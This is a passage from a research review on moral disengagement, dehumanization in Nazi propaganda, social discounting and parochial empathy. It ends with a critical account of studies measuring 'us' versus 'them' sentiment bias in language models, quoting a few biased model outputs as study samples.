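Bandura thinks researchers pay too little attention to how strongly people resist hurting those they see as human. In 1968, American soldiers massacred about 500 Vietnamese women, children and elderly men in the village of My Lai. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw a terrified woman holding a baby, with another child clinging to her leg. He put his helicopter in the line of fire and told his gunner to shoot fellow Americans if they tried to harm the villagers. He flew a dozen villagers to safety with the help of other helicopters, then went back for a two-year-old boy who was holding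 on to his dead mother. Thompson explained that he had a son about the same age. He served in the same army and the same war as the killers, so neither the army nor the war can fully explain what they did.

### Support for military force after 11 September

Reichert describes a telephone survey by McAlister, Bandura and Owen (2006) that asked a random national sample of Americans about military force. The questions covered several kinds of disengagement, including approving of lethal means on moral grounds, disowning responsibility for the effects, playing down civilian casualties, and blaming or dehumanizing the enemy. The attacks of 11 September 2001 happened partway through the survey, so the researchers could compare answers from before and after.

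Disengagement was higher after the attacks. People who disengaged more also gave stronger support to immediate strikes on suspected terrorist bases abroad and to bombing Iraq. In the statistical analysis, disengagement accounted for the attacks' entire effect on support for force, so among equally disengaged people, those who answered after the attacks supported force no more than those who answered before. Men and less educated people disengaged more. Disengagement also accounted for all of the demographic differences in support for strikes on terrorist bases, but only some of the differences in support for bombing Iraq.

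The timing makes this more informative than a single peacetime survey, because it shows disengagement rising after a threat, among people who were deciding what their country should do next. But the attacks also made people frightened and angry, and either emotion could have increased both disengagement and support for strikes. Reichert notes that the researchers did not control for such alternative explanations, so the result is a correlation.

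Much of the research in this area measures "disengagement" with a questionnaire called the Peace Test, which asks whether people agree with using force under each of 15 conditions. Agreeing with force under most of these conditions is close to supporting a particular war, so some of the correlation between "disengagement" and support for war may just reflect the similarity of the questions.

People who agree that force is justified are not necessarily making excuses. In a survey of nine countries that Reichert summarizes, people who justified an invasion mostly cited self-defence or the defence of others, and less often retaliation or revenge. An American who thought after 11 September that force was morally justified might have been making excuses, or might have been making a reasonable judgment about a real attack.

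### Words for minds in Nazi propaganda

Propaganda lets researchers follow what perpetrators wrote over many years without relying on what they remembered or admitted afterwards. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, studied English translations of 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. They used a dictionary of 326 terms to count words for mental states in the passages about Jews, which totaled roughly 57,000 words. The terms covered agency, the capacity to reason and act on purpose ("plan", "think"), and experience, the capacity to feel ("hurt", "enjoy").

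People tend to care more about someone whose feelings they recognize. If denying that Jews had minds helped make mass murder possible, words attributing mental states to them should have become rarer before it began. If this denial mattered little, the use of such words should have shown no consistent trend. The researchers dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved from more limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians in Belarus and Lithuania.

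Experience words declined in passages about Jews before July 1941, while agency words showed no reliable trend. In passages from the same propaganda that were not about Jews, both kinds of word became more common over the same period, so the decline in experience words was not part of a general change in style. Negative emotion words in the passages about Jews showed no trend, which suggests that growing hostility does not explain the decline either. Words about death, health and purity became more common, which fits propaganda that compared Jews to a disease.

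After July 1941, agency words became more common in the passages about Jews. "Plans", "evil", "sadistic" and "hatred" appeared more often, and "benevolent" and "honor" less often. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists had begun to portray Jews as demons, intelligent and deliberately wicked. They speculate that this helped justify the killings to the many executioners who felt revulsion after shooting civilians. But the immediate jump in agency words was almost as large in passages that were not about Jews (0.45, against 0.47 in those that were), so it is poor evidence that the portrayal of Jews had changed. The trends diverged afterwards, though the change in trend in the passages about Jews fell just short of statistical significance. The shift towards words for malice is better evidence that propagandists had begun to portray Jews as demons.

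The earlier decline is also less certain than it looks. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and the main result depends on the 30 that came before July 1941, scattered over almost 14 years. It was statistically significant (p = .032), but the researchers ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran. The dictionary counts words regardless of whose feelings they describe, so "hurting" in a sentence about Jews hurting Germans would count as an experience word in text about Jews. The researchers call the results suggestive and say that many of the effects were small.

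### Whether the excuse comes before the harm

The dates in the propaganda study do not show whether dehumanization came before harm, because the Nazi state had been persecuting Jews since 1933. Some of the decline before the mass killing could have been a way of justifying that persecution.

Bandura writes that people do not ordinarily do harm until they have justified it to themselves. A sceptic might say that they act out of anger, fear or obedience and think up the justification later. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, interpret Bandura as saying that people first decide what they want to do and then delude themselves into thinking it permissible. On this reading, the excuse comes between the decision and the harm, and it makes a difference only if the person would otherwise have backed out.

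The best way to test whether people's beliefs about a group make them more willing to harm it is to change those beliefs and measure the effect. Enock and Over did this with two fictional political parties. In their first experiment, 208 British participants read ten comments about each party from people who did not want to vote for it. Seven of the comments about one party included words such as "rats", "vermin" and "cockroaches". The comments about the other party were similar but had no animal words. Participants were more willing to harm the party that was compared to animals, for example by signing a petition to dissolve it or by restricting its funding. They saw its members as less likeable, but not as having fewer uniquely human traits. The slurs increased support for harm, apparently by making people dislike the party.

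*Back to basics*, a review of research on dehumanization and human rights by Zlobina, Bettinsoli and colleagues (2023), also offers evidence that beliefs can come first. In one experiment, people who read a dehumanizing description of Muslims said they would be more willing to torture Muslim prisoners of war than people who read a humanizing one. A study that followed teachers over time found that those who dehumanized Roma children at the start of the year were more likely to place them in lower-track schools. Reichert also describes a randomized experiment by McAlister in which persuasive messages changed attitudes to military force, at least for a short time. Americans who saw Russian soldiers express guilt about the invasion of Ukraine became less supportive of war crimes against those soldiers.

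In the experiments, the researchers changed what people read or saw before asking them about harm, so the results show that excuses can shape attitudes toward harm as well as justify past harm. But the experiments measured responses such as signing a petition, and did not test whether people would shoot someone or torture a prisoner.

Some testimony from real killing supports this. Bandura repeats an account by Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, of a Nazi camp commandant who said that guards degraded people before killing them to make the work less distressing for those operating the gas chambers. This could explain the humiliation that puzzles critics of the dehumanization hypothesis. If the commandant was telling the truth, the guards humiliated people to make themselves see them as subhuman, which they would hardly have needed to do if they already saw them that way. But he had an obvious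 motive to make his own camp's cruelty sound practical.

There is also evidence that harm comes before dehumanization. Zlobina and colleagues describe research on personal accounts of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, which found that the more Hutu took part in killing, the more they dehumanized their former Tutsi neighbours. In some regions, others had forced them to take part. People who were forced to kill had not talked themselves into it beforehand, so their dehumanization of the victims looks like a way of living with what they had done. These accounts depend on memory, though, and perpetrators have reasons to describe themselves as reluctant.

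Experiments on this second route have given mixed results. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (Brennan, Enock and colleagues, 2025) reviews them. Castano and Giner-Sorolla asked people to imagine aliens who had died in large numbers. Participants credited the aliens with fewer uniquely human emotions when humans were responsible for the deaths. Čehajić and colleagues found something similar when they reminded Serbian participants of their group's responsibility for the genocide of Bosnian Muslims. But some crucial effects were not statistically significant, and several samples were small groups of students.

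Brennan and colleagues tested the same idea in larger studies of climate change and fast fashion, and found no such effect. Their results make it doubtful that people routinely dehumanize anyone their group has harmed. The results are weaker evidence about war, because people probably feel less guilt about using too much petrol than about shooting a neighbour.

On current evidence, excuses for harm are probably both a cause and a result of it. A change in how people see a group can make them more willing to support harming it, and killing can change how killers see their victims. Bandura's idea of gradual disengagement allows for both, since a small act and the excuse for it make a larger act easier. Its weakness is that it fits almost any sequence of events. A better test would be to question the same people before a war, during it, and after their side had committed a known atrocity. None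 of the recent wartime surveys did this.

### Excuses in wartime writing

People will write down many of their excuses for harm, whether they need them to do it or to live with it afterwards. Wartime writing should therefore include official statements, news reports and memoirs that make killing sound necessary or harmless, along with open hatred of the enemy. Bandura points out that even grammar can help excuse harm, as when "the village was destroyed" leaves out who destroyed it.

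Much propaganda also works without calling anyone vermin. *The (moral) language of hate* cites research in which propaganda increased support for violence by recalling old conflicts, presenting its own side as the victim or encouraging revenge. If developers removed every slur from a language model's training text, most of this material would remain. A model could learn from it to describe civilian deaths without hostile words, much as a military press officer would.

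Writing that excuses wartime harm may also contain sincere statements of principle. Bandura cites a study in which adolescents who broke the law far more than others held much the same abstract moral values. If people at war are similar, they will write that nobody may harm civilians and then explain why the civilians in one village were an exception. Training a model to predict the next word in such writing could teach it both the rule and the exception.

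## How human empathy and obligation fall with distance

People care more about their own family than about some others, even in peacetime and without needing an excuse. Most would give up more for a sister than for a colleague, and more for a colleague than for someone on the next street. Psychologists call this decline social discounting, and they can measure it in money.

The standard task goes back to *Social Discounting* (Jones and Rachlin, 2006). Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, starting with the closest. They then make a series of choices about one of those people, such as the 20th. The first choice is between getting $85 themselves and having that person get $75. The participant's amount then drops in steps of $10 to $5, while the other person's stays at $75. Someone who takes $75 for themselves but turns down $65 so that the other person gets $75 has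 a crossover point of $70, so giving the 20th person $75 is worth about $70 to them.

Jones and Rachlin found that this amount falls along a curve called a hyperbola:

v = V / (1 + kN)

N is the other person's place on the list, and v is what the participant would give up for that person to get $75. V is what the participant would give up for someone at distance zero, closer than anyone on the list, and k determines how steeply generosity falls as N increases.

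For example, a hypothetical participant with V = 80 and k = 0.05 would give up about $76 for the closest person (80/1.05), $40 for the 20th (80/2) and about $13 for the 100th (80/6). She would give up slightly more for the closest person than the $75 that person would receive. The amount she gives up falls by $36 between the 1st and 20th person and by only $27 between the 20th and 100th, and it never reaches zero.

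Generosity falls to half of V at position 1/k, which for her is the 20th person. Real values are in this range. *What Makes You Generous?* fitted the curve to average answers in China and found a k of 0.074 for people raised in cities and 0.044 for people raised in the countryside, so generosity halved by about the 14th person in the city group and about the 23rd in the rural group. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting* (Ishii and Eisen, 2018) got a better fit for Japanese and German participants by adding an exponent, and *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity* needed different formulas for Chinese and French students.

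### Villages where closeness made no difference

Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, reviewed earlier studies that used this task and found that 40 of the 43 groups tested were American, university students or both. They ran a version of it with 40 American undergraduates, 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia. Participants ranked the 20 people they felt closest to outside their own household, then chose between keeping something and giving it to one of them. The stakes were real, worth between half a day's and a full day's wage. In Bangladesh, the stakes were rice rather than money, because money might have damaged relationships in the village.

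As expected, the American students' estimated generosity score for an unrelated person needier than themselves fell from 0.71 for the closest person to about 0.41 for the 20th. The Bangladeshi score stayed at 0.15, and the Indonesian score went from 0.67 to about 0.64, not a statistically significant change. In all three places, people gave more to those they thought needier than themselves than to those they thought better off. Villagers in Bangladesh explained that giving to someone who isn't in need looks like a claim to be superior. In the Indonesian setting, people who don't share a windfall face public shame.

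The Bangladeshi result is hard to interpret because 160 of the 200 villagers gave nothing to anyone. An analysis without them also found no effect of closeness, but it included only 35 people. The main analysis stopped at the 20th closest person, so it shows that these villagers treated close and less close friends alike, but gives little evidence of how they would treat a foreigner. Still, the result is good evidence that the American curve comes partly from American norms about giving.

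### When the other group becomes a rival

The discounting curve describes a steady decline in concern with social distance, not a contraction over time. The 50th person on the list gets less than the fifth, but would have got less last year too. Conflict can reduce what the 50th person gets. It can also lead people to enjoy a rival's pain, which the formula can't represent because v stays above zero as long as V and k are positive.

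*Their pain gives us pleasure* (Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that varied only the relationship between two groups. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to one of two problem-solving teams, the Eagles or the Rattlers. Some participants learned that only the first team to finish 100 tasks would win extra cash. Others learned that each team could win separately, or that the two teams would win together. Everyone then read about small events in the lives of both teams' members and rated how bad and how good each one made them feel. The events, such as "Brandon got soaked by a taxi driving through a puddle", had nothing to do with the contest.

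The table shows how differently people responded to the two teams, in standard deviations. Schadenfreude is pleasure at someone's misfortune, and Glückschmerz is displeasure at someone's good luck.

| Response | Competing | Independent | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More empathy for own team's misfortunes | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| More empathy for own team's good luck | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| More Schadenfreude towards the other team | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
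| More Glückschmerz towards the other team | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Among cooperating teams, only the gap in empathy for good luck was statistically significant. So a group label alone produces some bias. Montalan, Lelard and colleagues (2012) also found this with pictures of hurt hands and feet, in *Behavioral Investigation of the Influence of Social Categorization on Empathy for Pain*. Competition roughly doubles the bias.

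These figures probably overstate the effect of competition a little. The researchers excluded 74 people for misremembering how the teams were related, all but two from the independent and cooperating conditions. Nearly all had thought the teams were competing. The exclusions therefore removed the people most inclined to see a rival, but only from the conditions in which the teams weren't competing. The mistake also suggests that many people assume two teams are competing.

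Participants knew that a rival minds getting soaked as much as a teammate does, but they felt less bad when it happened to a rival, or enjoyed it. In a separate version of the study, 57 people rated how bad or good the events made the team members feel, and they gave both teams the same ratings.

A gap between two teams could come from extra warmth towards one's own side or coldness towards the other. To separate the two, a second experiment, with 48 people, added players who belonged to neither team. The comparison suggested that the gap came mainly from antipathy to the rival team. In later experiments, the bias was just as strong after participants heard that their team had pulled ahead or had already won. If that holds outside the laboratory, ending a threat is not enough to restore concern for the people who posed it. A visual cue that made the two teams look less like unified groups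 did reduce the bias.

Threat can reduce empathy for another group even when that group has nothing to do with the threat. In *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain* (2025), Chinese participants briefly frightened by unpleasant pictures of animals felt less empathy for the pain of people of another race. A second experiment found a similar effect with students from another school. But danger doesn't always narrow people's concern. In *Social Discounting under Risk*, participants facing risk discounted others less steeply than those who were not, mostly because they were more generous to the tenth person on their list.

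### What football fans will do for a rival

None of these reactions to soaked strangers required the participants to sacrifice anything. In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010) let football fans reduce another fan's pain by taking pain themselves. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and watched a supporter of his own team or of a rival team in pain before choosing whether to help. According to *Us and Them*, a review by Cikara, Bruneau and Saxe (2011), the pain was an electric shock and helping meant accepting half of it.

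The best predictors of helping a fellow supporter were activity in the anterior insula, a region that often responds when people see others suffer, and the concern the fan reported feeling. The best predictors of refusing to help a rival were a low opinion of him and activity in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with reward. So some fans apparently found the rival's pain rewarding, and those fans were the least willing to relieve it. Because the clubs were rivals long before the study, it can't show that concern for rival supporters was ever higher.

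A later study, *Empathic Responses Are Reduced to Competitive but Not Non-Competitive Outgroups* (Richins, Barreto and colleagues, 2019), compared two outgroups, which makes it possible to separate distance from rivalry. It scanned 69 University of Exeter students while they watched animations in which an object hurt or harmlessly touched another student's hand. The participants rated the pain of fellow Exeter students at 89 out of 100, against 83 for students from Cardiff and 82 for students from Sussex. But the anterior insula responded more to painful events than to harmless ones only when the victim was from Exeter or Sussex, and not when the victim was from Cardiff, the competitive outgroup.

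Cardiff is the closer of the two universities, and the Exeter students saw it as both more similar to their own and the bigger rival. If distance alone reduced empathy, Cardiff's students should have received more of it. This is only suggestive evidence that rivalry affects empathy separately from distance. The researchers chose the sample size for the ratings, not the scans. They also used a fake news article to try to change which university seemed like the rival, but it had no effect.

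### Empathy for one's own side

In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) define parochial empathy as the difference between the empathy a person feels for the ingroup and for the outgroup. They found that this difference was a better predictor of how people treated outsiders than their general level of empathy. This is a reason to doubt that making people more empathetic in general would remedy a lack of concern for outsiders.

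Their first experiment put 84 English-speaking Americans in a problem-solving contest against a team of Arabic speakers. The participants read about good and bad things that had happened to members of both teams and said how they felt. Afterwards they could solve up to 20 extra problems, each earning ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent Society. A week later, 68 of them said what share of American visas should go to Arabs. They also divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

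Average empathy was only slightly higher for Americans than for Arabs (80.7 against 78.3, or 0.23 standard deviations), even though the United States had been fighting in at least one mostly Arab country since 2001. But the gap varied from person to person, and people with a larger gap solved fewer problems for the charity, gave less to the drone victims and wanted fewer visas for Arabs. These correlations were modest, all above .24.

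Bruneau and colleagues found the same pattern among Hungarians asked about refugees and Greeks asked about Germans. In all three samples, empathy for the outgroup was associated with more help and less harm to that group, while empathy for the ingroup was associated with less help and more harm to the outgroup. The harm was mostly passive, meaning withholding help or stopping others from giving it. A Hungarian moved by the hardships of other Hungarians may therefore be more willing to let refugees go without help. Because the researchers measured empathy but did not change it, another attitude, such as nationalism, could explain both the empathy and the treatment of the outgroup.

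Nobody tested these people before the hostility began, so the results are equally consistent with a long-standing preference for their own side and a withdrawal of concern. Experiments suggest that the gap can shrink. In *Minding the Gap* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2015), participants showed a smaller empathy gap between their own team and a competing one after reading short descriptions of the competing team's members as individuals. Descriptions of what the members were thinking and feeling worked best. They seem to have worked by making it harder for readers to register which team a person was on.

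### Children who think everyone has to help

*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) argues that in several respects children's moral concern narrows as they grow up. This contradicts a common view that small children care about their families and learn, through reasoning, to care about strangers. The article reviews studies that asked children whether one person has to help another, mostly comparing ages five to seven with ages eight to ten.

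In one set of stories, a child had fallen over or was hungry, and the person nearby was a parent, a friend or a stranger. The youngest children in all five countries tended to think everyone had to help. Older children's views depended on where they lived.

| Country | Older children's view of friends and strangers |
|---|---|
| Germany, USA | Only parents have to help |
| India, Japan | Friends and strangers generally still have to help |
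| Uganda | Even more likely than younger children to say friends and strangers have to help |

The narrowing is therefore not a fixed stage of growing up. Marshall and colleagues suggest that older American children have absorbed the idea that people may do as they like, and children's explanations in a study of physical distance support this. Five- to nine-year-olds and adults in the United States judged whether a bystander had to help someone nearby or far away. Younger children were more likely to say the bystander had to help at either distance, and pointed to how sad or badly hurt the person might be. Older children said things like "everyone gets to choose what they want to do".

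The largest age differences concern animals. When American children aged five to nine had to choose whom to save, they tended to pick two dogs over one person, while adults picked one person over 100 dogs. Children also tended to save ten pigs over one person, while adults chose the person over 100 pigs. Later studies found similar results in Poland and Spain. When children placed different beings in zones, four-year-olds put more animals at the centre than ten-year-olds did, but ten-year-olds put more people there, so the circle does not shrink evenly on all sides.

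Studies of what children do with their own belongings often show the opposite trend. As they get older, children give more stickers to strangers and are more willing to give something up to correct an unfair division. They also become more likely to share equally with outgroups and to support correcting inequalities between children of different races. Other research finds that toddlers readily help strangers but that this becomes less common with age. Marshall and colleagues consider the evidence on behaviour too mixed for a firm conclusion and base their claim on judgments alone.

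That makes the claim rather narrow. A five-year-old who says a stranger "has to" help gives up nothing by saying so. Adults tell small children to be kind to everybody, and some children may just be repeating the rule. They may also not realise that helping one person can leave less for another, as Marshall and colleagues suggest. If so, some of the later narrowing comes from learning about this trade-off rather than from caring less. The difference between Germany and Uganda is harder to explain this way, because Ugandan children learn about the trade-off too.

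### Whether unequal concern is a failing

Marshall and colleagues take no position on how wide a child's circle of moral concern should be. Many adults in the United States, however, blame someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative, and they admire helping strangers only when the helper's family doesn't lose out.

Christian theologians have long defended this under the name *ordo amoris*, the order of love. Augustine, writing around 400, held that all people deserve equal love but that nobody can help everyone, so each person should first help those whom place, time or circumstance has brought close, as if by lot. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, thought people should also love those closest to them more intensely, but he allowed that a stranger in extreme need can come before one's own father if the father's need is less urgent.

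The phrase returned to politics in early 2025, when US vice-president JD Vance used it in an argument about immigration. He said that love starts with family, then extends to neighbours, fellow citizens and finally the rest of the world. Pope Francis replied in a letter to American bishops that the true order of love is found in the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller rescues a wounded man whose people are hostile to his own.

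Philosophers can defend special obligations without theology. A mother owes her daughter things she owes no other child, because the daughter depends on her and she took on the role of mother. Friends owe each other loyalty because of what they have shared, and someone who would drop a friend whenever a stranger had a slightly better claim is not a good friend. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man stops to check whether morality permits him to choose her, he has had "one thought too many".

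Impartialists argue that pain is equally bad wherever it happens and whoever has it. In Peter Singer's best-known example, anyone who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would be wrong to leave her there to save a pair of shoes. Singer thinks a child dying of poverty overseas has the same claim, since distance doesn't make her death less bad. Impartialists can still approve of parental love for its good effects, as Singer does, but they reject spending a fortune on one's own child's comforts when the same money would keep several strangers' children alive. Critics reply that this asks too much of people. They also object that impartialists defend a mother's behaviour without capturing her reasons, since she doesn't love her son for the sake of good results.

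Much of this dispute depends on whether closeness adds to what we owe some people or reduces what we owe everyone else. There is a strong case that it adds special obligations. A father has reasons to pay for his daughter's piano lessons that don't apply to other children's lessons, but they don't make another girl's broken leg matter less. These reasons also apply only to the person who has the relationship, so they offer little help to a language model asked in later experiments to rank family members against strangers when none of them are its own relatives.

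A falling discounting curve therefore doesn't prove a moral failing, though a steep enough one might. Rivalry is harder to defend, because the Eagles who enjoyed a Rattler's bad day had no duty to anyone that required it. The order of love also doesn't excuse a passer-by who leaves a wounded enemy soldier at the roadside, unless he has to look after someone closer to him at that moment.

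## Sentences about "us" and "them" from 77 language models

When Cikara and colleagues put strangers into two teams that had nothing to compete for, people still felt a little more for their own team. A language model has no team, but it has learned from a great deal of text in which people call their own side "we" and the other side "they". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues tested how those two words affect the sentences 77 models write in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024).

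Hu and colleagues gave each model the words "We are" or "They are" and let it finish the sentence. After discarding fragments and near-repeats, they had at least 1,000 sentences of each kind per model. A sentiment classifier then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. One GPT-2 model wrote that "we" were "a group of talented young people who are making it to the next level" (positive). OPT-IML wrote that "they" were "just a bunch of dumb f**ks" (negative). The researchers say a model shows ingroup solidarity if its "We are" sentences are more often positive than its "They are" sentences, and outgroup hostility if its "They are" sentences are more often negative.

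Chat assistants often don't complete a bare phrase like "We are". GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. The researchers therefore gave these models a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a new sentence beginning with "We are" or "They are".

### Reading the odds ratios

The results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A preprint by Hu and colleagues (2023) lists the raw counts for the smallest GPT-2 model, which wrote 482 positive sentences out of 1,000 about "us" and 271 out of 1,000 about "them". The odds of a positive sentence were 482 to 518 (0.93) for "us" and 271 to 729 (0.37) for "them". Dividing 0.93 by 0.37 gives an odds ratio of about 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the pronoun made no difference. The published ratios come from a regression that also adjusts for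 sentence length and vocabulary variety, which barely changes the ratio for this model.

Of the 56 models that could complete the bare phrases, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. Across all 56, about 48% of the sentences about "us" were positive, against 32% of those about "them", an odds ratio of 1.93. About 12% of the sentences about "us" were negative, against 22% of those about "them", an odds ratio of 2.15. Hu and colleagues describe these results as "93% more likely" and "115% more likely", but those percentages refer to odds, not probabilities. The models wrote more positive than negative sentences even about "them", so "hostility" here means only that they were less favourable to "them" than to "us".

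A model can also have a high hostility ratio because it rarely writes negative sentences about "us". LLaMA-13B had a ratio of 7.9, more than three times that of the smallest GPT-2, yet only 14% of its sentences about "them" were negative, compared with 28% for GPT-2. Its ratio was high because only 20 in 1,000 of its sentences about "us" were negative.

### Negative sentences that are not hostile

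A negative sentence about a group isn't necessarily hostile to it. "They are starving" is negative, but it could come from a famine relief appeal. One model's apology to customers for an inconvenience counted as a negative sentence about "us". *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025), a later study of newer models, has the same problem. The words that made its sentences about "them" more negative included "enemies" and "blame", but also "victim" and "vulnerable", which people often use out of sympathy.

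It is also unclear who "they" are. They could be burglars or a favourite band, while "we" on the web is often a company advertising itself. The preprint partly addresses this by sorting the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and adjusting for topic. After the adjustment, 44 of the models still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility, so differences in topic don't fully explain the results.

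The test is good evidence about biased language but weak evidence about moral concern, because even a truly hostile sentence isn't a decision about anyone's welfare.

### The same gap in human writing

Hu and colleagues ran the same test on human sentences from four large collections of text that developers use to train models. Across the four, the ratios were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility. Solidarity did not differ significantly from the human average in 44 of the 56 models, and hostility did not in 42. These models may still differ from the human average, because 1,000 sentences of each kind give only a rough estimate for one model. Pooled together, the models were somewhat more biased than the human text.

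*Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), a commentary on the study, concludes that the models "likely captured" these prejudices from their training data. The resemblance alone doesn't prove this, because the classifier might rate any sentence containing "they" as slightly more negative, which would create the same gap in human and machine writing. A better test is to change the training text and see whether the model changes.

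### Fine-tuning on partisan tweets

Training models from scratch on text without the bias would have cost too much, so Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 12 existing models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets from American Republicans or Democrats. The models were still learning to predict the next word, and nobody rewarded them for being hostile.

Solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and hostility from 1.83 to 6.50. The smallest GPT-2's sentences described "them" as "capable of acting as an agent of change" before the fine-tuning, as "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican tweets, and as "just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic tweets. Hostility also rose substantially in the BLOOMZ models, which were already trained to follow instructions and had shown no significant hostility before.

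The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 again on edited versions of the tweets. They removed half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half made little difference, but removing all the sentences of one kind reduced the bias further. When they removed all the sentences of both kinds, the bias returned to about its original level or below, and solidarity almost disappeared.

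This is the strongest evidence that the bias comes from text, because the researchers changed the text while keeping the model and the training method the same. A quirk of the classifier can't explain why the same model became much more biased when trained on one set of tweets than on an edited version of that set. The general anger of political Twitter can't explain it either, since the edited tweets were still partisan. The researchers also used one sentiment tool to choose which sentences to remove and another to score the results, so the improvement isn't just an artifact of using the same tool for both.

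The experiment shows that text can produce this bias, but not that it produced all of the bias the models started with. Fine-tuning comes last and may affect a model more than the same text would have earlier in training. The researchers also tested the effect of removing biased sentences on only one very small model, GPT-2. They removed positive sentences about "us" and negative ones about "them", which left tweets that favoured "them". A model that learned only from those tweets should have preferred "them" too. GPT-2 did not, probably because it kept some of the bias from its original training.

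Prama and colleagues offer weaker evidence that the choice of training text matters. OLMoE, a small open model, scored 78% lower on outgroup hostility than the average of the other models they tested, and they attribute the difference to the absence of social media from its training text. But OLMoE differs from those models in many other ways. Its training text included a large general web collection, and Hu and colleagues found the bias in collections of that kind.

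### Base models and assistants

The fine-tuning on tweets made models more biased, but post-training seems to reduce bias. The table gives the preprint's ratios for base models and the assistants developers built from them.

| Model | Solidarity, base | Solidarity, assistant | Hostility, base | Hostility, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.22 | 1.37 | 3.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.69 | 1.39 | 5.65 | 0.94 |
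| Llama 2 70B | 2.12 | 1.11 | 4.67 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.52 | 1.32 | 8.42 | 1.27 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.74 | 1.77 | 3.01 | 1.38 |

Measured hostility was much lower in the assistants than in the base models, but the two groups had different prompts. The base models completed a bare phrase, while the assistants were given a web sentence as context and told to write a new one. The assistant version of Gemma could do both tasks. Its hostility ratio was 1.27 with the instruction and 8.66 with the bare phrase, which was slightly higher than the base model's ratio. For Gemma, then, the change of prompt accounts for the whole fall in hostility.

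Hu and colleagues also compared some base and instruction-tuned models on the same bare phrases. Instruction tuning lowered the hostility ratio by about a quarter and did not significantly lower solidarity. This fairer comparison suggests that the effect of instruction tuning is real but much smaller than it appears in the table. Models that developers had also trained on people's preferences showed less of both biases, but that comparison again mixed the two prompts.

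*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same prompts for base and tuned models. All ten of its Chinese models favoured "us" over "them". Tuned models such as DeepSeek-V3 had ratios of about 1.4 on both measures, while the base models were noticeably more hostile. Written Chinese has separate words for a male or mixed "they" and a female "they", and the base models were more negative about the female group. Most tuned models were not, but Qwen3-8B had about 50% higher odds of writing something negative when "they" were women.

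Tuning may also reduce some kinds of bias more than others. The 2026 version of *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* reports that instruction tuning often narrows the gap in sentiment, but that gaps in toxic language are more persistent. A tuned model can therefore write more positively about "them" on average and still produce more toxic language about "them" than about "us".

### Conversations with real users

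The laboratory test used random web sentences as context, but people who talk to a chatbot supply their own. Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are" and found about 25,000. The models' ratios were 1.80 for solidarity and 1.57 for hostility. The users' ratios were 1.86 and 2.58, so the users were considerably more hostile.

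In the laboratory, GPT-4 had shown no bias, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.00. One of the two collections contains only conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the preprint gives ratios of 1.71 and 1.40 for the models' sentences in it. This suggests that a good result on a neutral prompt may not hold up in ordinary use, though the figures combine the two models and so don't show that GPT-4 itself became biased.

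Hu and colleagues think the models may be responding to biased users. Users may also have asked for some of the sentences, such as a line in an advertisement or a villain's speech, and the researchers did not separate these from sentences in the model's own voice. In the Chinese conversations, Liu and colleagues found a strong preference for "us" in the models' replies but no significant one among users, which suggests that imitation of users is not the whole explanation.

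### Newer models with a political side

Most of the 77 models are old, and results from GPT-2 or Llama 2 are a poor guide to an assistant released in 2026. Prama and colleagues tested five models that were recent in 2025, both with no assigned role and in the role of an American liberal or conservative. GPT-4.1 scored every sentence for bias from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores for sentences about "them" from four of the models.

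| Model | No role | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

Both roles made every model's sentences more hostile. Without a role, the words closest in meaning to "they" in the models' sentences included "lovely", "gorgeous" and "beautiful", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sentences express dislike of an unnamed "them". With either political role, the closest words included "hypocritical" and "intolerant". Naming the opposing party as the target raised hostility by another 9.1% on average in the liberal role and 7.7% in the conservative role.

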